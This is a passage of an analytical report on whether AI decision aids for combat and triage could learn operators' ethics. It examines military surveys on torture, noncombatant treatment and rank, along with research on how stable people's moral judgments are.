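The first statement about torture specifies that it will save a life. Support is only five points lower in each service without that condition, so most of the support does not seem to depend on a comrade being in immediate danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* pointed out that Army rules at the time prohibited even physical contact during questioning. Human Rights First blamed senior civilian leaders, arguing that their equivocation about what counts as torture had led troops to think such conduct was acceptable. If so, the answers partly reflect what troops had heard from their leaders, and the same people might have answered differently under another administration.

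Roughly 40% of frontline troops were willing to allow torture in some circumstances. Under the "rules first" compromise, a filter that removes torture from the list of options would therefore be the main safeguard for a large minority of profiles, not just a precaution against the occasional rogue operator.

The statement about personal risk is the most useful one for the squad under fire from a house, because the law leaves that choice open. It is a rough version of Walzer's principle that soldiers should accept risk to spare civilians, but three quarters of the troops did not endorse it. A learner could not turn the answers into weights, because the statement does not specify how much risk the soldier would take or how much danger the noncombatant is in. The same soldier might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury to pull a child off a road but refuse a one-in-ten chance.

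Soldiers' willingness to report a comrade is harder to interpret, because it reflects both concern for civilians and loyalty to the unit. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) found that 44% of soldiers said they would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 38% for stealing from one, and 36% for mistreating one. A similar share, 37%, would report someone for failing to follow General Orders, the standing rules for troops in Iraq. If soldiers stayed silent mainly out of indifference to Iraqis, they should have been much more willing to report offences that had nothing to do with Iraqis. It seems more likely that many of them would not report a comrade for anything.

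A soldier may refuse to report a killing because he gives a comrade a very high weight, and a learner could easily mistake the refusal for evidence that he gives the victim's life a low one. The two motives would lead to different behaviour at the house. A soldier who cares little about villagers would call in mortars even if no comrade were at risk, while a soldier who is merely loyal would not. Probes would therefore have to vary the danger to villagers and the danger to comrades separately.

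### What the troops said they had done

According to Harben, about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. The rate was nearly twice as high among troops with a lot of anger or combat exposure. The Sun Journal reported that about a third of all the soldiers and Marines had insulted or cursed civilians in their presence.

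Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army Surgeon General, presented the findings to reporters on 4 May 2007. Pollock argued that the troops were not acting on these thoughts or torturing people, and credited military training for this. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* also reports Pollock as saying that the Army had already added more battlefield ethics to its teaching.

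The survey cannot test the claim about torture, because none of the five conduct questions mentioned it. As a claim about mistreatment in general, it is too generous, because ten per cent of the 1,767 people surveyed, about 177, said they had mistreated noncombatants. Still, Pollock was right that there was a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Most soldiers did not agree that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, but only a small minority said they had hit or kicked one. The Army's researchers expected something like this, because earlier work in social psychology had found only a weak direct link between the two.

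The gap between hostile views and hostile acts is a problem for anyone who wants to build an AI from an operator's answers. If Pollock was right, training and leadership keep soldiers from acting on hostile views. A soldier who would like to hit a detainee might hold back because a sergeant is in the room and a court martial could follow. An operator profile built from that soldier's answers would record the hostility but not the restraints. Engineers would have to identify those restraints and add them back as rules.

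Published figures for 2006 also conflict. Some accounts say 9% of soldiers damaged property unnecessarily, while Warner and colleagues give 173 out of 1,320, or 13%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the Army's "approximately 10 percent" for all mistreatment, because those 173 soldiers would make up 9.8% of the whole sample, without counting any Marines or the soldiers who had only hit someone.

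The figures for willingness to report a killing differ too, at 55% of soldiers in Human Rights First's list and 44% in Warner's. HuffPost reported "a little more than half" at the time, which fits the higher number. Some analysts may have left blank answers out of the total while others counted them, but that would raise every percentage in one set of figures, and the set with the higher figure for reporting has the lower one for property damage. It seems safest to use ranges of 9 to 13% of soldiers for property damage and 44 to 55% for willingness to report a killing.

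### The 2007 survey

General David Petraeus, who had taken over from Casey, responded to the findings with an open letter to the troops. "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy," he wrote, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. About four months later a fifth team, MHAT V, put the same questions about conduct and reporting to soldiers in Iraq, and 2,279 soldiers completed the survey between 2 September and 23 October 2007.

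The two samples differed in rank, sex and time in Iraq, so the team used a regression model to adjust for these differences. The adjusted figures below estimate how a male junior enlisted soldier nine months into a deployment would answer. The raw figures are from Warner and colleagues.

| Happened at least once | 2006, raw | 2007, raw | 2006, adjusted | 2007, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
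| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Members of the unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Members of the unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% | 5.7% | 4.3% |

Very little changed. The team highlighted the fall in "modifying" the rules of engagement, the only difference that met the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.024). But if nothing had really changed in any of five independent comparisons, at least one would still meet that threshold about 23% of the time. For this reason, the same team used a stricter threshold of 0.01 for a set of 33 questions about combat, and the fall in "modifying" the rules would not have met it. The rise in property damage just missed significance (*p* = 0.054), so it would be unwise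 to infer either an improvement or a decline from the table.

The last two rows also measure something different from the first three, and they are a poor guide to how many individuals broke the rules. They cover "members of my unit", so if one squad bent a rule, everybody in the company who heard about it could truthfully answer yes. A unit could also in principle "modify" its rules by adding restrictions, so a reported modification wasn't necessarily for the worse.

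Willingness to report a comrade fell by one to four percentage points on all six statements. Warner's figures show it falling from 44% to 41% for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Meanwhile, the soldiers were seeing less combat. The adjusted proportion who had come under attack or ambush fell from 66% to 52%, and the proportion who had met hostile reactions from civilians fell from 56% to 44%. Conduct towards civilians stayed about the same despite the calmer conditions and the general's letter. Warner and colleagues note that no systematic ethics training programme existed yet.

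### How precise the percentages are

News reports usually give a survey's margin of error, and for these surveys it is the least of the worries. When a sample includes several people from each of many groups, the 95% margin on a percentage is approximately:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

Here *p* is the proportion who agree, *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number from each group, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. If soldiers in the same company are no more alike than soldiers in general, ρ is zero and the last factor disappears. The margin for dignity and respect is then about 2.7 points for the soldiers and 4.5 for the Marines.

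Soldiers in the same company are alike in some ways, though. In 2007 the researchers asked for 25 soldiers from each company and found that company membership explained 5.5% of the variation in personal morale and 14.6% of the variation in ratings of unit morale. They did not report a figure for moral attitudes. Assuming the 2006 survey also took about 25 people per company, the soldiers' margin of error grows to about 4 points if moral attitudes cluster by company as much as personal morale does, and to almost 6 if they cluster as much as ratings of unit morale do.

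That is still small next to the disagreement within each service, but it affects comparisons between the two. The nine-point gap between soldiers and Marines on dignity and respect is unlikely to be due to chance under the weaker clustering, but could be under the stronger. The 15-point gap on reporting a killing is unlikely to be due to chance under either. The three-point gaps on torture are too small to distinguish from chance even with no clustering.

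### Who answered, and what they were answering

The margin of error is valid only for a random sample, and these samples were not random. For the 2006 survey, officials told reporters that they had chosen the units with the most combat exposure. In 2007, eight combat brigades each had to supply eight frontline companies and two support companies. Local medical staff and commanders selected the companies and the individuals, often by taking whichever platoon had time off that day. The researchers had no reason to think that anyone had picked soldiers to influence the results, but they warned that the sample did not represent the roughly 138,000 Army soldiers then in Iraq.

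This is a serious flaw for judging the ethics of the Army as a whole, and it probably makes the Army look worse than it was. It matters less here because an AI that advises a squad under fire, or sorts casualties after a roadside bomb, would mostly work with frontline troops, the people the surveys reached.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect" is absolute and sets a higher standard than the law does. A soldier could refuse to respect villagers who hide bombs for insurgents and still take great care not to harm them. The soldier might also doubt that those villagers were noncombatants. As the Department of Defense told Congress, fighting an enemy who is mixed in with civilians blurs the distinction. The results would not distinguish someone who objected to the word "all" from someone who despised Iraqis.

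Neutral answers have a similar effect, since they count among the 53% of soldiers who did not endorse dignity and respect. Since 47% of soldiers endorsed dignity and respect and 17% wanted to treat all noncombatants as insurgents, at least 36% endorsed neither. Among Marines it was at least 45%. An engineer who coded every failure to agree as hostility would misrepresent many of these soldiers and Marines. The researchers also acknowledged that nobody had validated the ethics questions, so there are no norms to show whether 47% is unusual for troops in combat.

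It is hard to know whether people answered honestly. The surveys were anonymous, and in 2007 the soldiers returned them in sealed envelopes. A fairly large percentage of those soldiers still left their unit details incomplete, perhaps because they worried about being identified or simply because they were bored. Hitting a civilian without cause is an offence, and the military's own medical staff distributed and collected the forms, so the conduct figures are more likely to be too low than too high. The attitude figures could be off in either direction, since some soldiers will have given the respectable answer and others may have wanted to sound tough.

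Operator profiles would make this worse because they cannot be anonymous. Each has to carry the operator's name or at least stay attached to the operator's machine. Many of the soldiers who admitted on an unsigned form that they would allow torture would presumably not say so in a questionnaire that their commander might read. The surveys may therefore show more disagreement than an armed force would find if it measured its operators openly, and the AI would learn the ethical views that operators were willing to have traced to them.

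### Twenty-year-old answers

The attitude figures date from 2006. Almost half of the soldiers in the sample were between 20 and 24 years old, so they are now in their forties, and most have probably left the Army. The troops surveyed were also fighting insurgents who lived among the population. Troops who expect to fight another state's army might think about civilians quite differently.

*The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009), a thesis by a Marine officer, describes the Marine Corps' ethics teaching before 2006 as stagnant. Clark credits the survey and several questionable incidents in combat with prompting the Corps to take the subject seriously again. The Corps increased recruits' training in its core values from 14 hours to 41.5. Clark believes the new training improved Marines' decisions in combat but cites no repeat of the 2006 survey questions to confirm this.

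Newer data on the same attitudes are scarce. The Marine Corps questioned more than 1,000 of its members about moral conduct between June and November 2007 and summarised the results for its commandant, but the Department of Defense's report to Congress omits the figures. The Navy's version of the mental health survey left out the ethics questions. The 2007 Army report focused on conduct rather than attitudes.

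Finding out how much today's operators differ would require a new survey, which could ask better questions. It could describe the house and the villagers and ask how much extra risk to the squad a respondent would accept to avoid using mortars, rather than whether they agree with a general statement. It could then repeat the question with one villager, ten villagers, or a house that might be empty. The answers would give a learner actual trade-offs to work with, and would separate people who object to the word "all" from people who would not make even a small effort to save a civilian.

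## What officers and cadets said, and how far the groups can be compared

About 94% of the soldiers in the 2006 survey were junior enlisted soldiers or non-commissioned officers, so it provides little evidence about the officers who command them. In 2013 an American major asked fellow students at a staff college most of the same questions. Nearly all of them said noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and one in seven accepted torture to save a comrade, compared with two in five of the soldiers in the 2006 survey.

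### The staff college survey

The US Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas teaches mid-career officers. For *Where Are We?*, Ellis (2013) invited 289 members of one class to fill in an anonymous questionnaire after they had finished the college's ethics course. Seventy-three responded: 71 majors, a captain and a lieutenant colonel. Each statement below drew 71 answers. The last column shows the chance that two officers who answered, picked at random, gave different answers, counting "neutral" as a separate answer.

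| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed | Chance that two officers differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 97% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Treat noncombatants as insurgents | 0% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 65% | 32% | 3% | 48% |
| Torture is permissible to gather intelligence about insurgents | 8% | 35% | 56% | 56% |
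| Torture is permissible if it will save a soldier's or Marine's life | 14% | 38% | 48% | 61% |
| I can distinguish noncombatants from insurgents | 27% | 37% | 37% | 67% |

Of the respondents, 94% agreed that someone should report a member of their own unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 93% for mistreatment, and 90% for needlessly damaging property. Ellis reports agreement above 90% on every such item, but the counts show that 62 of 71, or 87%, agreed for disobeying General Orders.

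### Agreement on principle, disagreement on torture

The officers' answers about torture suggest that one profile could not serve them all, although an engineer who asked only about dignity and respect would conclude that it could. Ten officers would permit torture to save a comrade, 34 would not, and 27 gave a neutral answer, even though the law bans torture absolutely and all of them had just taken a course that covered it. A neutral answer could mean that the officer was undecided, thought it depended on the case, or approved but preferred not to put that in writing. A learner would have to treat these three kinds of officer differently, but it could not tell them apart.

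The officers also disagreed about whether they could tell noncombatants from insurgents, which is a question of fact. Only about a quarter thought they could. A profile that recorded only their values would leave out this difference, just as it would leave out a disagreement between two operators about whether the house is empty.

Ellis also showed the officers a passage in which Michael Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tell soldiers to take the same care around the other side's noncombatants as they would around their own citizens, and to accept extra risk in doing so. More than three quarters agreed with it, but their comments varied widely. One officer wrote that caring for noncombatants "as if they were our fellow citizens is correct". Another accepted that sparing civilians means additional risk to soldiers and called it "the moral thing to do". A third needed to think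 of noncombatants "in ways that does not have them equal to U.S. citizens" to carry out the mission at all. A fourth wrote that patience begins "to wear thin" when people are mortaring and sniping at you from among the population.

At least one officer agreed with the passage but expected civilians to take up arms for the enemy and so lose their protection. At the house, that officer might call in mortars much sooner than the one who spoke of fellow citizens. The passage also doesn't specify a trade-off that the choice model needs, which is how much a villager counts against a soldier. It only establishes that soldiers should value a foreign villager as they would an American one.

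### How precise is one in seven?

With so few people, the margin-of-error formula for large surveys becomes unreliable. It would give a margin of zero for the statement that nobody endorsed, as if one more officer could not possibly have agreed. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the proportion who agreed, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 of 71 officers, the interval runs from about 8% to 24%. For 0 of 71, it runs from 0% to about 5%.

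Elsewhere in the thesis, Ellis writes that 16% of American officers would permit torture to save a comrade, but the counts support 14%. This difference is tiny compared with the width of the interval. The interval also assumes that the 73 respondents were a random sample of the class, but they were volunteers. Ellis rightly describes the results as indicative rather than definitive.

### The international officers

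The 16% figure appears where Ellis compares the Americans with foreign officers at the same college. Another student, Major Phillip Breton, was giving the foreign officers the same questionnaire, and Ellis reports Breton's early results. Of the foreign officers, 19% would permit torture to save a comrade and 62% would not. To gather intelligence, 16% would permit it and 70% would not.

Fewer international officers than Americans were neutral, so both approval and opposition were higher among them. Two international officers picked at random would give different answers about torture to save a comrade about 54% of the time, slightly less often than two Americans. But they are more likely to be on opposite sides. The chance that one would permit it and the other oppose it is about 24%, compared with 14% for the Americans.

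These figures are preliminary because Breton's analysis was unfinished, and Ellis warns that the sample was too small for statistical significance. The international officers also came from many armed forces, so the split could reflect differences between countries as easily as differences between colleagues in the same force. A developer who wanted to match an AI to one of these officers would need to know which, because nationality might predict a good deal about the officer's views if the split is between countries, but very little if it is between colleagues.

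### Soldiers and officers side by side

The gaps between Ellis's officers and the soldiers of 2006 are very large for opinion research. Among the officers, 97% endorsed dignity and respect, against 47% of the soldiers. Similarly, 65% against 25% were willing to take a personal risk, and 14% against 41% approved of torture to save a comrade. Sampling error cannot explain these gaps. Even if soldiers in the same company gave very similar answers, the true gap on each of the five attitude statements would plausibly be at least about ten percentage points.

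The low response rate is a bigger worry, since officers with harsh views may have ignored a classmate's survey about ethics. But for the whole class to match the soldiers on torture to save a comrade, about half of the 218 officers whose views are missing would have to approve of it, more than three times the rate among those who answered. To match the soldiers on dignity and respect, only about 31% of the missing officers could endorse it. Some bias is likely, but bias that large is hard to believe.

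So the two groups probably did answer differently. Why they did is another matter, because almost everything about the surveys differed at once:

| | Soldiers, 2006 | Officers, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 57% junior enlisted, 37% non-commissioned officers | Nearly all majors |
| Age | About half aged 20 to 24 | Mid-career |
| Setting | Iraq, during a deployment | A college in Kansas |
| Recent teaching | Whatever their units had provided | 16 hours on ethics and just war |
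| Wording on respect | "All non-combatants" | "Non-combatants" |
| Wording on misconduct | "I would report" | "should be reported" |
| Who took part | Units with heavy combat exposure | A quarter of those invited |

The changes in wording matter more than they seem to. Ellis dropped the word "all", which some of the soldiers may have objected to. The statements about misconduct changed even more. A soldier can believe that somebody should report a killing and still know that they would keep quiet, so the officers' 94% and the soldiers' roughly half measure different things.

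Because of the college's ethics review, Ellis asked officers what conduct they had ever observed or experienced, rather than what they had done on one deployment. Half of them had come across troops verbally abusing noncombatants. They had whole careers to look back on, so this does not mean that officers behaved worse than soldiers.

The statement about risking one's own safety is the best single comparison because its wording is the same in both surveys, so phrasing cannot explain the 40-point gap. The respondents' location still could. A private in Iraq might have to take that risk for a noncombatant in danger the same afternoon, while a major in a classroom could agree with the statement without facing that prospect.

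Attitudes may also have changed between 2006 and 2013. Ellis reproduces results from a 2009 survey in Iraq by the Army's centre for professional ethics. Most of those respondents were junior enlisted soldiers too, yet 70% said they would report a unit member they saw injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while published figures for 2006 range from 44% to 55%. The difference could be due to new training, a quieter war or a different sample. Since soldiers of similar rank differed by at least 15 points in surveys three years apart, rank need not account for the whole gap with the officers.

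Ellis nonetheless offers the explanation that officers grow over a career, from knowing the Army's values to living them. The surveys can't support this, because most of the majors joined as officers and, from the start, the Army selected and educated them differently from the soldiers of 2006. To test for growth, a researcher would need to compare majors with lieutenants or, better, follow the same people for ten years. The ethics course is no more convincing as an explanation, since Ellis noticed that nobody's comments referred to anything it had taught.

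In a hypothetical pool with equal numbers of soldiers and officers who answered as these two groups did, rank would account for about 31% of the variation in views on dignity and respect, 16% on personal risk, and 9% on torture to save a comrade. A developer could therefore infer much more about an operator's values from their rank than from whether they were a soldier or a Marine. But on torture, more than nine tenths of the variation would be among people in the same group.

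### Rank within a single survey

A researcher can remove many of these confounds by asking every rank the same questions in the same period. The Canadian forces did so in their Human Dimensions of Operations Survey, which collected 2,512 responses from five task forces sent to Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010. Its ethics questions drew on the American ones. Agreement with statements of the law of war rose with rank.

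This supports a link between rank and attitudes better than the American comparison does, since neither the war nor the wording can explain the pattern. It does not show that promotion improves anyone's ethics, because higher ranks are also older and an army may promote people who already take its rules seriously. Messervey, Howell and colleagues (2011), in *Rapport sur le Sondage sur l’éthique de la Défense de 2010*, likewise found that rank was among the most important demographic variables explaining differences within Canada's defence workforce, although their survey dealt with ethics at work, not noncombatants.

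The Canadian researchers also asked whether troops would intervene, which the American surveys had not asked. Depending on the task force, between 73% and 92% of troops said they might or would report an incident to stop Canadian soldiers mistreating noncombatants, and between 85% and 97% said they might or would intervene. It is easier to say "might" than the "would" used in the American surveys, so the levels are not comparable. The difference between the two Canadian answers is still informative, because someone who would stop a comrade but not report them evidently cares about the victim and is also loyal to the comrade. This supports the suspicion that many American soldiers who refused to report a killing were not indifferent to it.

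### The combatant's trilemma

If shared training brought everyone to the same view, an armed force could make its operators' ethics uniform before any AI learned from them. The political scientist Andrew Bell tested part of this idea in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (2022). He compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), who train part-time while studying at civilian universities.

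Bell's measure is the "combatant's trilemma", the idea that soldiers must trade off military advantage, protecting their own forces and protecting civilians. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a civilian house. An airstrike destroys the outpost without risk to the unit but may kill the family. An assault on foot spares the family but endangers the unit. Doing nothing avoids both risks but leaves the enemy in place and still a threat. The squad under fire from a house faces the same trade-off in choosing between mortars, an assault and withdrawal.

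Bell turned the trilemma into statements that set one of these values against another. The cadets said how far they agreed that it is justifiable to kill a civilian intentionally to accomplish a mission or to save a soldier, and whether they would risk their unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. These statements improve on questions about dignity and respect because nobody can endorse everything at once. But like the 2006 statements, they contain no quantities, so a learner could not turn the answers into weights. Killing a civilian intentionally is also illegal whatever the benefit, so only the statement about unit safety concerns a choice that the law leaves open.

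| Trade-off | First-year cadets | Final-year West Point cadets | Final-year ROTC cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian to accomplish the mission | Leaned against | More strongly against | More strongly against, with a smaller shift |
| Killing a civilian to save a soldier | Leaned in favour | Leaned against | Still leaned in favour |
| Risking the unit to limit civilian deaths | Ambivalent, or put the unit first | Put civilians first | Little or no change |

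First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC started from similar views. Civilian students' views stayed about the same over their years at university, so growing up probably does not explain the change. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (Bell, 2024), a later account of the research, covers 1,126 trainees and adds a third route to a commission, the three-month Officer Candidate School. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the laws of war.) Like ROTC, Officer Candidate School produced little or no change when the choice was between the safety of civilians and that of the unit.

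The ICRC notes this resistance in *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, saying that concern for the force and for military advantage works against the training. It makes sense that cadets would sacrifice the mission to protect a civilian before they would sacrifice a friend. But the house scenario involves the same trade-off, and only four years of full-time immersion changed how they responded to it.

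Bell surveyed trainees at the beginning or the end of their programmes, so the final-year cadets were different people from the first-years. If cadets with little concern for civilians were more likely to drop out of West Point, average concern would rise even if no one changed their mind. Final-year cadets have also had longer to learn which answer the Army prefers. And "training" here means law, military ethics and military life together, so the comparison can't show which of them has an effect. Adding hours of legal lectures alone might not help.

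Bell also looked for effects on conduct by surveying American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their units' leaders. Leaders from West Point enforced the laws of war more often than other leaders but were no stricter about rules in general, which suggests that the difference was not just due to stricter discipline overall. They also seemed to place more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, though those differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders stressed the ethical reasons for protecting civilians gave civilians much higher priority, even after Bell accounted for enemy threat, morale and several other factors.

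However, each veteran rated both the leader and the unit, so someone with fond memories of a deployment may have rated both generously. Stanford University's *Can Law and Ethics Limit Harm to Civilians in War?*, a notice for a talk by Bell, says there is still limited evidence that such norms shape conduct on the battlefield.

### A shift in the average is not agreement

Bell's results show that intensive training can shift a group's views, but not whether it makes the members agree more with each other, which is what matters for an AI that learns from one of them at a time. Suppose that 60% of first-year cadets think it justifiable to kill a civilian to save a soldier, and 40% of final-year cadets do. The majority has changed sides, but in either year, two cadets picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. If training lowered the share further, to 10%, they would disagree 18% of the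 time.

Comparing cadets by political leaning tests more directly whether shared training removes differences. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave civilian protection a higher priority than Republican-leaning ones. The gap was "partially resilient" to training, meaning some of it remained after long exposure to the Army's teaching on combat ethics and the laws of war. Bell and colleagues explain the gap with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account in which people on the left and right base their moral judgments on different concerns.

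The study took place in ROTC, where training did little to change how cadets weighed civilians against soldiers. A more intensive programme might close more of the gap. A difference between party averages also doesn't make party a good substitute for measuring the individual, since many Republican cadets may be more protective of civilians than some Democratic cadets.

Even so, the result creates a problem for operator profiles. If each machine took on its operator's priorities, how carefully an army's machines treated civilians would vary partly with their operators' party politics. This would happen even if nobody asked about party, because the probes would pick up the same priorities. An army that serves governments of both parties would find that hard to justify to its own public, let alone to the villagers.

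## Whether an operator's ethics is a stable trait

Four years at West Point seem to change how cadets weigh civilians against soldiers, so an operator's ethics can shift over a career. Anyone building an operator profile has to worry about changes over much shorter periods. Suppose an operator normally counts a villager's injury the same as a soldier's but, in the week after a friend's death, answers as if it counted a fifth as much. In the choice model, with β at 1, a machine that learned from the operator's usual answers would go into the house on foot 88% of the time, and one that learned from that week's answers would do so 40% of the time. The second machine would keep going in at that lower rate long after the operator had calmed down.

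Matching an AI to its operator's ethical profile makes sense only if the profile records a lasting view. If profiles mostly record moods, the case for a written standard gets stronger, because a rule stays the same after an ambush and an operator's views may not. Unstable views are also a problem for the position that a human should make every moral decision, since the freedom to reconsider also allows a person to decide in anger.

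### The designers' case

Cohn and colleagues, who measured operator profiles for DARPA's programme, describe decision-making attributes as stable psychological traits. They argue that the trait stays fixed and only its expression varies with the situation, a principle they call invariance. In their example, a medic turns to the critical patients once enough lives are safe. They warn that researchers who ignored this principle would mistake adaptation for inconsistency.

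The designers' claim that an operator's ethics is stable is easier to defend because they store a profile as a curve, not a single score. The curve allows for some variation, so a medic who usually, but not always, saves the larger number can answer differently on Tuesday and Friday even if the curve hasn't changed. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that the curve itself changes.

The three experiments, spread over a year, offer little evidence that an operator's ethics is stable. They tested whether probes can tell people apart and whether a close match predicts trust, but not whether the same medic would get the same profile six months later.

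### Answering the same question twice

Psychologists have mostly used civilians to study whether people give the same moral judgments when asked twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people in Britain and the United States six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. About a week later, the same people judged the same acts, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched between "should" and "should not". More than half of the participants switched on at least one dilemma. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions.

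Most of the changes look like noise. Changes made for good reasons should have lasted, but in a third week, someone who had just reversed their answer had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. This noise makes a profile built from one sitting less reliable, but people may still hold settled views.

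Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used choices closer to triage. Participants saw pairs of invented patients and decided who should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave the same answer to the easy cases more than 99% of the time. In three cases that divided the participants, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time, and only five were consistent throughout. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Changes were most common when the two patients came out nearly equal under the weights that person gave to their traits.

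The choice model predicts this pattern even if nobody's values change. If an operator picks an option with probability *p*, the chance of getting different answers on two occasions is:

$$2p(1-p)$$

Even with fixed weights, the operator who goes in on foot 88% of the time would contradict themselves in 21% of repeats, and the operator who goes in on foot 40% of the time would contradict themselves in 48%. A different answer in a close case is therefore weak evidence that an operator's view has changed.

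Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a medic's answers from last week would help an engineer predict that medic's answers today only slightly better than a colleague's answers would.

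The comparison understates how distinctive people are, though. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more error. Even a simulated participant who followed one rule perfectly scored only 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the simulated participant made no random choices, and a person with fixed weights and some noise in their choices would also have scored below 89%.

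Elapsed time gives a better test, because noise should be as large after a day as after a week, while a real change of view should grow with time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Models fitted to two of a person's sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12, so most people's views probably drifted very little over two weeks.

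Some people drifted more than others. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median by how often they changed their answers and, separately, by how much their fitted models changed. Personal AI models made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. In three of four tests, errors for the less stable group also increased as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. A developer could therefore identify the difficult cases by measuring everyone more than once. We can't infer how many people are too changeable to profile, because a median split always puts half of them in the less stable half.

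An AI can't tell from people's choices alone which changes to follow. The steadier participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well.

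All three projects studied volunteers with nothing at stake, over days or weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the 2025 study, fewer than a third stayed long enough and passed the attention checks. Those who remained were probably more careful than average, so these results may make people look steadier than they are.

### Anger and combat

Soldiers' experiences in a war could change their views much more than two weeks of answering questionnaires would. In the Army's 2006 survey, high anger and heavy combat were associated with nearly double the rate of mistreating noncombatants, and Harben reports that a positive screen for a mental health problem was too.

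A person's anger could be a lasting trait or a passing reaction. Some people are habitually angry, and a profile that recorded their anger would describe them correctly. But Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?* describes anger as a common response to a traumatic event in battle. This anger can outlast the event. In one survey of soldiers back from Iraq, 71% found it hard to tolerate "the stupid stuff" that people do.

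*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) compared several possible influences on unethical conduct using standardised coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations conduct shifts when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting, and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

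Warner and colleagues also found combat more important than PTSD. On their scale of combat experiences, each extra point multiplied the odds of mistreating a noncombatant by 1.07, after adjusting for age, rank, mental health and other factors. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base averaged 19 points and the others 8, a difference that roughly doubles the odds. PTSD made no difference after the adjustment, but only 28 soldiers in the sample had mistreated anyone, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

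These results concern conduct. A soldier who hits a detainee after an ambush may believe that same evening that it was wrong, and might answer a probe the same way before and after the ambush. Each soldier answered only one survey, so the results can't show whether combat changed anyone's views or only made them harder to live up to. The distinction matters less to an engineer who learns from field records, because the records would include the blow either way. Until somebody has tested probe answers given the day after an ambush, it would be wise to assume they are not typical.

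### An hour of training

Leaders can also try to change soldiers' views deliberately. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement in conduct, the general commanding a division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Warner's team designed a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Each level of leaders taught the level below, down to the sergeants, who led discussions with the soldiers they fought beside. The discussions followed a script and used clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, including scenes of a village search after a battle and a child who might be a fighter.

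The researchers studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The pre-training answers came from 397 soldiers the Army surveyed in August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training ran from December to January. About three months later, the researchers randomly selected 500 soldiers from the brigade, and 421 of them filled in an anonymous form.

| | Before training | After training |
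|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
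| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Would allow torture to gather information | 34.0% | 22.8% |

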